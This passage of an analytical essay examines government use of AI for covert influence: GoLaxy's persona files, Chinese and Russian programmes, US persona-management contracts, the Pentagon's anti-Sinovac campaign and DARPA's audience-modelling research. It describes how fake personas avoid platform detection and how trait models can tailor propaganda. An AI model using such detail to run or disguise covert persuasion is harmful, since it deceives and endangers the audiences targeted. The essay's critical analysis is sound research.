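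Neither man shows why a government should answer a large hostile campaign with one of its own. A platform that finds 5,000 fake accounts can delete them without posting any replies. Marcellino gave The Intercept no evidence that automated replies would work better than deletion, and Yayboke relies mostly on the football coach's saying that the best defence is a good offence.

### What the GoLaxy files show

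The most detailed evidence about a rival's system comes from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of the company's internal files. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted chunks of the Chinese text into a language model to find out what he had. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was very sceptical at first. Goldstein and Benson later put the archive online in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could examine it.

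GoLaxy calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, according to the *New York Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In the files, the company describes software that collects social media posts, builds a psychological profile of each target and creates a fake persona tailored to that individual. The software then converses as this persona and adapts to the replies. By comparison, Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would sort people into clusters with 10 or 20 variables, which was considered good enough.

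In an August 2025 essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the two researchers wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". They also reported that the company had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. But *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage in which they added that its active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific. GoLaxy denied the account when the *Times* asked. Such profiles are evidence that someone collected data, much of which may have been public, but not that a fake person ever wrote to anyone profiled.

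Most of the files have no date, and those that do come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Some therefore predate ChatGPT, and it is hard to tell which of the features in the archive ever existed at the same time.

The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists the Communist Party's cyberspace committees in Qinghai and Tibet among GoLaxy's customers, along with a buyer recorded only as "A Unit". Military and intelligence agencies often use that label to hide their names in procurement records. These entries are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state bought something from GoLaxy. They don't show that anyone bought the persona system, and a party committee in Tibet would have plenty of domestic uses for the company's older monitoring software.

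GoLaxy is close to the state. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of Chinese procurement records, company websites and the leaked files, Ohlberg (2026) traces the company to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body. GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the academy's computing institute. Yet Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the firm. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) wrote only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. GoLaxy deleted the section of its website on government relationships when the *Times* contacted it in 2025. It may have been hiding real clients or removing claims it could not support.

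Ohlberg's account of how well the system worked is much less frightening than the sales material. The fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money, which would be surprising if its product worked as advertised. Western platforms had become so good at spotting coordinated accounts that GoLaxy gave up on bulk automation. Instead, it made each persona post from one device, with a stable internet address and in a single time zone. This makes the personas harder to catch but more expensive to run in large numbers.

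The files are therefore good evidence that a firm with state connections tried to build and sell personalised automated persuasion. They are weaker evidence that the system worked, and they don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

### A market built for local officials

Most of the Chinese demand that Ohlberg found had little to do with the United States. GoLaxy was already selling software to monitor public opinion in 2009, and its advertising used the previous year's contaminated milk scandal as an example. In 2016, the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to public anger online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus began buying software to warn them of criticism, and many companies competed to supply them.

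Many of these suppliers also sell tools for counter-messaging. One Beijing company's "Army Dog" system lets a manager assign tasks to paid or volunteer commenters, give them talking points, coordinate their timing and track what they post. People still write or approve much of the material. Ohlberg found that fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing in 2026, although suppliers were adding language models such as DeepSeek's to their products.

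This domestic market has spread abroad partly because Chinese scandals can start on foreign platforms. Even officials in small cities now ask suppliers to cover Western social media and to control thousands of fake accounts. They want to avoid trouble with their superiors, and would presumably want the same software even if the Pentagon had never bought any.

An operation that OpenAI uncovered also had a large staff. A ChatGPT user who appeared to have links to Chinese law enforcement tried to get help drafting a status report on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The report mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. The operation used thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms, and its staff ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. The report is much firmer evidence of a large rival campaign than GoLaxy's brochures,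 because the user was trying to describe work in progress. It also suggests that the campaign's size came from its staff as much as from its AI.

### What China's armed forces have asked for

Chinese military researchers wanted automated persuasion before language models were good enough to provide it. Marcellino and colleagues describe the work of Li Bicheng, who spent most of his career at military research institutes. In 2019, Li and a researcher from Base 311, the Chinese military's only known unit devoted to influence operations, published a design for software that would run fake people online. A command centre would send the software a topic and a tone. The software would choose a model to write posts in a suitable character, monitor public opinion to decide when to publish them, and coordinate several fake people at once. Li complained that existing software ignored personality, age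 and occupation, so its posts were easy to identify and delete.

This is some of the best evidence that a state wanted a dangerous feature before the market supplied it. But there is no public proof that anyone built Li's system, and commercial laboratories produced the part he lacked, software that could write like a particular person.

In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a congressional commission that he had found no direct evidence of the Chinese military using generative AI for influence operations. Chinese military authors seem to have paid little attention to ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after its release. They then proposed fake accounts that could hold long conversations, and "precision cognitive attacks" that would use data on a person's preferences to tailor messages to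 them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the military could adopt the technology whenever it chose, since even the original ChatGPT would have met its basic needs. He also suspected that political caution might hold it back, because a model can produce statements that the Communist Party forbids.

Procurement records from 2023 and 2024 show that the interest went beyond journal articles. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 public requests from the Chinese military for AI and related technology. Some were for software to generate or detect deepfakes, and they concluded that the military was trying to develop AI for psychological warfare and for targeting people's beliefs and emotions. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons.

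The 9,000 requests cover everything from language models to autonomous vehicles, and the researchers deliberately did not count them by purpose, so the figure does not show how much China spends on influence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University centre, counted contracts that the military awarded in those two years. It found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. This looks rather like the scattered American buying that MITRE described, although these contracts also cover every military use of AI.

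Both collections probably lack the purchases that matter most here. Ohlberg notes that Chinese military and intelligence units rarely disclose what they buy. Beijing TRS, a large supplier, names the Ministry of State Security as a customer. It also sells software for managing online commenters, but it is unclear whether the ministry bought it.

### Russia's Social Design Agency

Evidence about Russian buyers comes mostly from leaks and law enforcement. The best-known supplier is the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the cloned news sites that RAND describes. Its campaign, which investigators call Doppelganger, copied the look of outlets such as the *Washington Post* and Fox News, filled the copies with pro-Russian articles, and used advertisements and fake accounts to attract readers. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains used in the campaign. An FBI affidavit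 alleged that the Russian presidential administration directed the agency and its partners.

The affidavit is strong evidence of state demand, though no trial has tested its allegations. It is weaker evidence of advanced technology, because ordinary fraudsters also register misspelled web addresses and copy banks' pages.

The agency's success is doubtful too. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studied files leaked from the firm, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that its staff exaggerated their results to their funders. They treated alarmed Western coverage of Doppelganger as proof that it was working. If Rid is right, officials who inflated the threat to warn the public also helped the agency keep its funding.

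In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, Hanhijärvi (2026) found that Russia's AI abilities fell short of its ambitions. The paper, written for a European centre that advises governments on hybrid threats, draws on research that ended in September 2025. Groups linked to Russia used AI tools available on the open market and could not devote significant resources to building their own. Hanhijärvi rated China well ahead, since groups linked to it could already use Chinese AI to gather data and tailor messages to individuals. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that Russia's automated influence program "is not very good."

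Some campaigns have reached large audiences. Hanhijärvi cites a pro-Chinese network of more than 30 YouTube accounts that used AI-generated voices to read its scripts and drew over 120 million views, but views do not measure persuasion. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Chinese efforts to influence Taiwan's 2020 election seem to have achieved very little, and that fake videos of Taiwan's president before the 2024 election reportedly gained little traction. The case for urgency therefore depends more on what rivals may soon be able to do than on what they have achieved.

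### How each side justifies the other

Chinese officials can point to American influence work to make the same argument that Marcellino makes. In 2011, journalists revealed Central Command's contract for fake online identities, and in 2022 researchers exposed a network of fake American accounts. Marcellino and colleagues think such reports almost certainly strengthened the Chinese belief that the United States was already using this technology against the Communist Party. Chinese intelligence analysts who favoured using social media to interfere in foreign elections presented the idea as a response to American interference.

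Chinese military writers use similar language. In 2022, two of them argued that their side "must have the courage to use social bots" because Western countries were smearing China. In 2023, another Chinese author warned that the US government was building an "influence machine" to subvert other countries from within. The Pentagon has reported that the Chinese government regards its influence operations as defensive. An American official can cite the Chinese articles as evidence of hostile intent when asking for a larger budget, and a Chinese official can then cite that request for the same purpose.

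Sales material can make this worse. A supplier may exaggerate to win a contract, and if the presentation leaks, reporters may describe the product as if it worked. Officials in the rival country then ask for something to match it. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, warns that developers and sellers have a reason to overstate how well their tools work. American suppliers have the same reason, and Chinese analysts presumably read their claims with the same alarm.

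But officials may cite a rival to justify a purchase they would have made anyway. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that Chinese agencies might keep paying for ineffective campaigns because they think this is what Xi Jinping wants. Showing a real race would require finding purchases that one side made because of the other's purchases. For example, a military might increase its spending soon after learning of a rival's programme, or ask for an unusual feature and name the rival system it wants to match. If both sides were instead adopting the same commercial technology, their interest would rise after a major product release, and they would build on the same or similar models.

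The public evidence fits governments adopting the same technology in parallel better than it fits governments buying because their rivals do. Chinese military authors took up generative AI after ChatGPT became famous. Haver found that the Chinese military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones, and that the military adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. These tools analyse information rather than spread propaganda, so they are only indirect evidence about influence work. But GoLaxy says it has also added DeepSeek to its products, Russian groups use tools available on the open market, and the Pentagon has put ChatGPT and Gemini on its own portal.

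There are also signs of imitation. Haver reports that Chinese military researchers have studied American uses of generative AI, probably to copy what works. The Intercept pointed out that the system on the US special operations wish list closely matches what GoLaxy is said to offer. One side may have copied the other, or the two militaries may have had the same fairly obvious idea once language models could write convincing posts. Rivalry probably has more effect on which features militaries request and how easily they get the money than on when the underlying technology arrives.

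### Defending without the same weapons

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to describing these purchases as defensive. Since the technology is the same, a government that buys it to counter its rivals could use it, in her words, "precisely in the same way that adversaries do". The purchase doesn't commit the buyer to restraint, and the rival has no way to check how the buyer uses the technology. Khlaaf also warns that outsiders can easily hijack agentic systems, so a military's own software might publish things the military never intended.

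Her objection applies most strongly to software that writes and posts messages, and a government can buy other kinds of defence. Probasco and colleagues, who take the Chinese requests for deepfakes seriously, recommend public awareness campaigns, cooperation with companies, technical standards and better detection tools. According to The Intercept, Goldstein and Benson called for a coordinated response to GoLaxy that would map and counter foreign propaganda. Goldstein now works on ways to tell AI personas from people. Even the 2023 paper led by Marcellino ended by recommending technical, policy and diplomatic measures to reduce the threat.

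A military could also misuse a good detector by testing its own fake accounts against it until they passed. But this takes an extra step, and a government can reduce the risk by giving detectors to platforms and election officials rather than to influence units. A campaign that teaches voters to recognise fake news sites is of little use to an attacker.

GoLaxy's troubles are some of the best evidence that defence can work. Platform detection forced the company to abandon cheap mass automation, and this didn't require flooding Chinese social media with American personas. The result may not last, since better models will make fake people harder to spot. Marcellino and colleagues thought in 2023 that the attackers had the advantage. Detection also works only if platforms are willing to act, and an American agency can't make a Chinese or Russian platform remove anything.

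That leaves a narrower case for buying influence tools, in places where hostile messages reach an audience without passing through a cooperative platform. A government might need to publish its own account there quickly and in many languages, and AI would help with that. But it could publish under its own name, without fake identities or software that picks out individual critics. Anyone who wants those features as well has to show that open messages fail and covert ones succeed, and neither Marcellino's remarks nor Yayboke's essay does so.

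## Persona management: what the contracts asked for and what the accounts achieved

Software for running fake people is a likely example of a persuasion tool that governments may have paid for but advertisers had no use for. In June 2010, an Air Force contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida published a notice headed "Persona Management Software". The office wanted licences for 50 operators, each of whom could run up to 10 false identities from one workstation. Every identity needed a believable background and an online presence that suited its supposed country and culture. Its posts had to seem to come from that country, and the office also wanted network services to hide the military's involvement. Operators would work at MacDill and in Kabul and Baghdad.

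Ntrepid, a new company, won the $2.76 million contract for US Central Command. *Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011), a request for Air Force records, gives a contract number that suggests the award came before October 2010. The public learned of the contract in March 2011, when The Washington Times (2011) reported that troops used the identities to infiltrate extremist groups' online forums and sometimes to spread disinformation there.

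The *Guardian* published a fuller account two weeks later, which Common Dreams (2011) reprinted. Central Command's spokesman, Bill Speaks, told the newspaper that the software supported classified blogging on foreign-language sites, including ones in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto. None of the posts would be in English, because the law bars the military from aiming such work at Americans. Speaks also promised that Central Command would not use the software on websites based in the United States, including Facebook and Twitter, according to Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet* (2011).

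Fifty operators with 10 identities each could run at most 500 identities at once, at about $5,500 per identity. That figure includes network services, so the persona software alone cost less. It is still far below the full cost of running a fake person, because it leaves out the pay of operators who can pass for locals in Pashto and the time of the officers who supervise them. Nobody outside the military knows how many identities the operators created or how long each one lasted.

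The $2.76 million contract was very small by the standards of military influence work. The ceiling on Peraton's 2021 order from Central Command was about 350 times as high, although a Peraton manager explained in Federal News Network's *Central Command awards a gigantic task order* that the order also serves other commands and agencies. Many companies could have afforded persona software at that price. If they didn't buy it, the most likely reason is that they had little use for it.

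The *Guardian* reported that the contract was thought to belong to Operation Earnest Voice, a programme that began in Iraq to combat al-Qaeda's online supporters and had reportedly grown to $200 million. Central Command never confirmed the link, and the $200 million refers to the whole programme, not to persona software. General James Mattis, then head of Central Command, told senators that Earnest Voice supported "web engagement" among other activities. His predecessor, David Petraeus, had said that the aim was to be "first with the truth". That aim seems at odds with the suspected use of invented people, although a false identity can post accurate information.

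It is still unknown whether Earnest Voice worked. In 2013 The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, requested records from Central Command, which withheld all 13 pages and released part of them only in December 2022. According to a 2013 study from the military's Joint Special Operations University, which the archive quotes, the military had not disclosed how it measured success, and news of the technology would encourage rivals to copy it.

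### Where the software came from

Five of the six items in the 2010 notice named a product from a company called Anonymizer, with the words "or equal". Only the persona software had no brand name. The Air Force could therefore buy most of the concealment as existing products. It gave suppliers only ten days to reply, which suggests that it expected to find a nearly finished product.

According to Dark Reading's *Lance Cottrell*, Cottrell began working on internet privacy tools as a physics student and founded Anonymizer in 1995, and its technology became the core of Ntrepid's products. Abraxas, Ntrepid's predecessor, had bought Anonymizer in 2008. The tools that hid an operator's location therefore passed from ordinary internet users to the military, the reverse of what the acceleration argument predicts.

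The history of the persona software is less clear. Richard Helms, who spent nearly 30 years at the CIA, founded Abraxas after the attacks of September 2001. Shorrock's *My Abraxas and TrapWire Saga* (2012) reports that the CIA was its main government client and that it also sold private intelligence services to multinational companies and investment funds. After Abraxas was sold, Helms's group kept 145 engineers and product lines "going back years", according to Ntrepid's *Richard Hollis Helms*. An intelligence agency or a corporate client may have paid for an early version of the persona software long before the Air Force published its notice, in which case the 2010 contract bought an existing capability.

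People were already faking identities online without the military's help. Courts had punished several Americans for it, including a New York lawyer who impersonated a scholar, and Facebook had a team that dealt with reports of false names. But the commercial trade in fake accounts and followers mostly sells quantity. A customer who buys 5,000 followers doesn't need each one to have a detailed background, and loses little if the platform deletes a few hundred. Central Command wanted a small number of identities that could withstand months of scrutiny from suspicious people. Neither the notice nor the press coverage gives a price for ordinary fake accounts in 2010, so they don't show how much extra the military paid for this.

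Later American campaigns also seem to have bought cheap fake followers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study of covert pro-Western accounts, describes Facebook pages that gained up to several thousand followers in their first few weeks, then lost some in the summer of 2021. The researchers think the pages' operators may have bought fake followers, which Facebook then deleted.

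State demand therefore probably led to persona software being sold as a package sooner than advertisers' demand would have, but most of the parts already existed. The design was also fairly obvious, since the Air Force's 2010 notice already included the stable internet address that GoLaxy later gave each fake person.

### From fake people to managed attribution

Ntrepid now calls its business "managed attribution", meaning control over what a website can learn about a visitor. For example, a police officer who looks at a suspect's page from a government computer may give the investigation away, so the software makes the officer look like an ordinary visitor from somewhere else.

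The customers are no longer only military. Ntrepid's *Who We Are* reports more than 50 government clients since 2010, and the company's *Capabilities Statement* (2023) adds Fortune 500 companies. Ntrepid also says it provides solutions before customers have expressed a requirement. If this sales claim is true, some of the new features come from the supplier's guesses about future demand rather than from government requests.

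Rivals sell similar products. In June 2026, the Air Force's Air Combat Command bought one from Authentic8 for up to $8.5 million over three years, after receiving six bids, according to HigherGov (2026). Two months earlier, the same command had received four bids for a purchase worth up to $1.8 million. HigherGov's *FA489026C0008* describes that purchase as software for "counter threat finance", the tracking of money that supports hostile groups. Several companies were willing to compete, though some of the bidders may have been resellers of the same product.

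This is reasonable evidence that tools for hiding online identity spread after 2010 and that government customers helped keep the suppliers in business, but much weaker evidence that propaganda tools spread. The recent purchases appear to be for research. Ntrepid's product records an operator's whole screen and keeps a verifiable trail for the data collected, which is more useful to an investigator than to someone posing as a villager. The same software could help a propagandist hide, but it wouldn't make a false persona convincing.

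### Generated faces

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) revealed an entry in a 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secret American military missions. The command wanted AI software that could generate people who looked like unique individuals but did not exist. Each would have several facial expressions and photographs good enough for a government identity card. The software was also to produce "selfie" videos with sound and a matching artificial background that social media companies' algorithms could not detect.

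The entry gave only one purpose, which was to gather information from public online forums. A year earlier, Special Operations Command, the parent organisation, had expressed interest in deepfake videos for influence operations and disinformation. So the faces, like the 2010 identities, could have been used either to gather information or to influence people. A person would still have had to operate them, although a later wish list also included software to do that work.

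Commercial research produced the basic technology for generating faces, propagandists adopted it for free, and special operations forces then wanted a version that was harder to detect. The wish list cited StyleGAN, a face generator that the chip company Nvidia released in 2019, as an example of the kind of software the command wanted. Within a year of that release, Facebook had removed a network of accounts that used such faces as profile pictures. The American covert accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 also used computer-generated faces.

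That version would be more dangerous, because many services now ask applicants for a selfie video to prove that they are real. Advertisers don't need to defeat this check, but criminals who open bank accounts in false names do, so the military was probably not the only potential customer. The wish list doesn't show that anyone delivered the software.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the technology had no legitimate use besides deception, and that American interest in it would embolden other militaries. Undercover investigators would presumably dispute the first point, since their job includes deceiving terrorist recruiters. The Chinese reaction to earlier reports of American fake accounts lends some support to the second. Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who advises the State Department, was more worried about Americans' trust in their own government, since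 most of the government wants the public to believe that it tells the truth.

### What the accounts achieved

No public evidence connects Ntrepid's software to a particular campaign, so nobody can directly judge what the 2010 purchase achieved. The best substitute is the set of accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in July and August 2022. Both companies named the United States as a country of origin, and Twitter also named Britain, but neither named an organisation. According to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022), the Pentagon confirmed that it was reviewing its psychological operations but did not confirm that the accounts were its own. A senior defence official later told Reuters that the researchers had flagged some of the accounts the Pentagon was already examining.

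Twitter gave Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory 299,566 tweets posted by 146 accounts over a decade. Some of these accounts belonged to an open American messaging programme, so these figures overstate the size of the covert campaigns. Meta supplied 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The covert accounts praised the United States and criticised Russia, China and Iran to readers in Central Asia, Afghanistan, Iran and the Arab world. They used invented people with generated faces, and sham news outlets that these people claimed to run.

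The accounts generally drew little response. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most popular accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their link to the US military. But two videos from the Central Asian campaign drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

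The accounts were also clumsy. In three of the four regional groups, they posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a strong sign of automation or tight coordination. The researchers had seen the same tactics in earlier operations by other states. Nothing in these accounts suggested that the Pentagon or its contractors had a decade's lead in running fake personas.

But these are only the accounts that the platforms caught. More convincing personas are less likely to appear in the data, so the study may understate how well covert campaigns work. Likes are also a poor measure of a persona meant to get into a closed forum, where its operator may prefer to post as little as possible.

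### The campaign against China's vaccine

The most disturbing operation overlapped with the period the 2022 study covered. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reprints a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen interviews with officials, contractors and researchers. In spring 2020, American military leaders feared that Chinese masks and promises of vaccines would win over the Philippines. Chinese officials were also claiming, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Psychological warfare staff and contractors in Tampa responded with fake accounts posing as Filipinos.

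Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X, formerly Twitter, almost all created in the summer of 2020. They told readers not to trust Chinese masks, tests or Sinovac, which became the first vaccine available in the country. Central Command ran a similar campaign aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, suggesting that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might forbid them. X identified more than 150 fake accounts that Central Command and its contractors operated from Tampa. The 2011 promise to stay off American platforms no longer held, whatever software the accounts used.

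At least six senior State Department officials had objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for such an operation. The Pentagon overrode them under a secret order from 2019 that let commanders bypass diplomats. A senior officer involved told Reuters that the planners "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. By June 2021, when President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail people who refused vaccination, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. But a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary, and distrust of China was widespread for other reasons. The low vaccination rate means a successful campaign could have done a lot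 of damage, but it isn't evidence that this one succeeded.

The operators did a poor job of hiding their accounts. Facebook staff told the Pentagon in summer 2020 that they had easily spotted them, and X traced the accounts on its platform through internet addresses and browser data, which persona management is meant to conceal. A Pentagon audit later found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to disguise where the accounts came from, and that commanders had not kept enough control over contractors. In February 2024, the same company won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services, which left it little reason to build more convincing personas.

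The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about COVID continued into the summer. The Pentagon has since cancelled parts of the 2019 order. It now requires commanders to work closely with American diplomats and restricts messages aimed at whole populations.

After defending the campaign in public, the Pentagon privately told the Philippine government that it had made "some missteps", according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). It admitted questioning Sinovac's safety to Filipino audiences. But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the US military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters cited, and declined to say whether contractors were. Who ran which account is therefore still in dispute.

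### Failure and harm

Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser who dismissed Russia's automated propaganda, is just as scathing about American efforts to suppress dissent and generate good press. He told The Intercept (2025) that they "have not worked very well", and can be embarrassing or counterproductive when Americans find out. He expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider". An officer who has to influence a country that few Americans understand may rely on a language model, which will tend to confirm what the officer already believes. If those beliefs are wrong, the campaign's many fake personas would all spread the same mistake.

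The 2022 figures support him, as does the comparison with open accounts. CyberScoop reported the researchers' view that the Pentagon's overt messages drew orders of magnitude more engagement than its covert ones. If so, the military is paying extra for secrecy and reaching fewer readers as a result.

However, engagement is an incomplete measure of harm, because someone who reads that a vaccine contains pork and decides not to get it may not like or retweet the post. Reuters also cites research showing that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, so a campaign against Sinovac could have put people off American vaccines too.

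An operation's failure can also do harm. When Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden, the backlash included attacks on health workers in an unrelated polio campaign. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials similarly feared that fake personas could undermine trust in the United States, even when the information they spread was true.

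Brooking allows for this when he calls the campaigns counterproductive, so the two arguments are compatible. Covert accounts can be bad at persuasion and still dangerous to the people they address. The vaccine campaign was dangerous because of its subject and the decision to overrule the diplomats. The software was ordinary, and a modest office could have run 300 accounts by hand. Better persona management might have kept the campaign hidden for longer, but the campaign was possible without it.

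The military's contractors have since found a simpler way to reach people. DiResta, who worked on the 2022 study, traced seven news sites linked to earlier Pentagon publications. The sites publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish, and don't seem to use fake people to promote their work. General Dynamics IT buys Google advertisements for all seven. That doesn't prove who commissions or edits them, and their small print mentions only US government funding. DiResta closely checked articles from one site and found that most of the facts were accurate. The propaganda lay mainly in which stories the site chose and how it framed them.

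Posts from the sites' main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of those were for 227 posts from a Spanish-language account that attacked China's role in Latin America, while 135 similar posts in English drew 2,426 views. DiResta infers that someone paid to promote the Spanish posts, but X has no full public archive of advertisements that could confirm this. Some readers asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check the claims. The sponsor still stayed well hidden, even without many fake personas, and DiResta found only one user across the whole network who correctly identified the US government as the source of the money.

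## Audience modelling: from research grants to simulated populations

In July 2011, four months after newspapers revealed Central Command's contract for fake online identities, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited scientists to help it build "a new science of social networks". Its call for proposals, *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), offered about $42 million for basic research over roughly three years. SMISC's researchers published their work, so the programme is a better test of whether public money produces methods that other people use than any covert contract.

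DARPA wanted SMISC to produce software for four goals: tracking how ideas and deceptive messages spread, recognising organised persuasion campaigns, identifying the people behind them and measuring their effects, and helping the military counter hostile messages with its own. The call listed technologies for each goal, including analytical tools such as sentiment detection for tracking ideas, and "automated content generation, bots in social media, crowd sourcing" for countering hostile messages. DARPA therefore seems to have considered answering propaganda with bots eleven years before ChatGPT. In the agency's milder public summary, *SMISC*, researchers study how bots generate content, and the tools help to counter deception with truthful information.

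DARPA also wanted a place to practise, and suggested either a closed social network of 2,000 to 5,000 volunteers or an online game with tens of thousands of players, in which a "red team" would run influence operations for the researchers to detect. The researchers also had to devise measures of how well such operations work.

In *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, the programme's creator, Waltzman, puts the final cost at about $50 million over four years and counts more than 200 published papers. None of the work was classified. Indiana University's *DARPA award* describes one of the programme's grants, $2 million for work with Lockheed Martin and the University of Michigan on a system to detect persuasion campaigns.

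Two hundred papers show that the money produced research, but not that anyone used it. In 2011, DARPA complained that the military depended on luck and "unsophisticated manual methods" to follow events on social media. In 2020, when it launched another programme on influence campaigns, it described the work as "largely manual and ad hoc", with analysts typing keyword searches into tools often developed for commercial purposes. SMISC had apparently done little to change how analysts worked. DARPA had a reason to make existing methods look bad when it wanted money for a new programme, but it also had a reason to mention its own successes.

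DARPA paid for SocialSim, a program that tried to predict how information spreads online. DARPA hired nine teams, according to the University of Central Florida, which won $12.5 million for two of them. A team led by a Carnegie Mellon psychologist received more than $6.7 million (Rea, 2017, *CMU Researchers Receive DARPA Grant to Forecast the Flow of Information Online*). One of the Florida teams planned to create thousands of software agents, some more emotional and some more rational, and let them react to one another. Its leader, Ivan Garibay, compared the result to a hurricane forecast, since it would predict how far and how fast propaganda would travel.

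UCF listed forecasting online sales among the possible uses, but that doesn't show that any retailer bought a forecast. DARPA planned to reuse some of the work, and suggested a SocialSim scenario about Syria as a test for its next programme.

### How an INCAS-type model works

That programme, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), began with a complaint about the digital marketing tools that analysts were using to study audiences. According to DARPA's *INCAS*, these tools "lack explanatory and predictive power for deeper issues of geopolitical influence". The state therefore started with commercial software, as the view that companies lead would predict, but DARPA wanted something that advertisers had not supplied. DARPA (2021) announced the research teams and explained its hypothesis that worldviews, morals and values predict people's responses to propaganda better than the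 personality and demographic traits that marketers use.

In *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)*, the programme's manager, Kettler (2020), used the example of a blog against an American military base to explain the idea to possible contractors. The software first identifies the message's purpose, which here is to make readers believe that the United States is poisoning their country and demand that it clean up and pay reparations. It also identifies the emotion, outrage, and the concerns that the message plays on, such as pollution, crime and sovereignty. DARPA wanted the software to recognise appeals to "moral/sacred values" even when the author only hinted at them.

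The software then looks at who responded and how strongly, and groups these people by their behaviour rather than by fixed categories such as women under 30. It infers each group's shared traits from what its members have written online. A marketing tool might report that a group is young and extroverted, while INCAS would try to establish how the group's members feel about hierarchy or individualism. Finally, the software links messages and responses over time and across platforms, so that an analyst can see whether a story is spreading, and among whom.

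DARPA scored most of these steps with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the software raises false alarms or misses real cases. Its targets for the end of the four-year programme were scores above 0.9 for spotting influence messages and above 0.8 for inferring traits such as worldviews. DARPA now lists INCAS as complete but gives no results and names no unit that adopted the tools.

One of the INCAS teams, at the University of Illinois, published results in *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023). The team collected 13,357 replies to CNN headlines on Twitter and trained language models to predict whether a particular user would react positively, negatively or neutrally. The best model was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when it had no information about the user and 43 percent for always guessing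 the most common reaction. Most of the improvement over that guess therefore came from reading the headline. Information about the user helped more with predicting how strongly they would feel.

Most people post too rarely for this method to work well. A follow-up paper, *Decoding the Silent Majority* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), used ChatGPT to infer users' moral and personal values from their profiles and old posts, then linked people who shared values, even if they were far apart in the social network. For users who rarely posted, this predicted the tone of reactions over 10 percent more accurately than the baseline. Researchers from a team DARPA had funded were now using a commercial language model, three years after the agency complained about commercial tools.

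### From detecting influence to aiming it

Kettler's plan called for two tests of the software. In the first, it had to estimate the traits of the people who would respond to a message, based on the message's themes. In the second, it had to estimate which themes a group would respond to, based on the group's traits. A defender can use the second estimate to guess a rival's next message, and a propagandist can use it to decide what to write.

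The Illinois researchers openly suggested such uses in their first paper. They wrote that publishers could test an unreleased message on different communities and revise it to avoid causing conflict, and that software could rewrite an email to get the reply its sender wanted. An analyst could also invent a person from a particular community to see how that person would react to an issue. A military unit that did the same would be doing target audience analysis.

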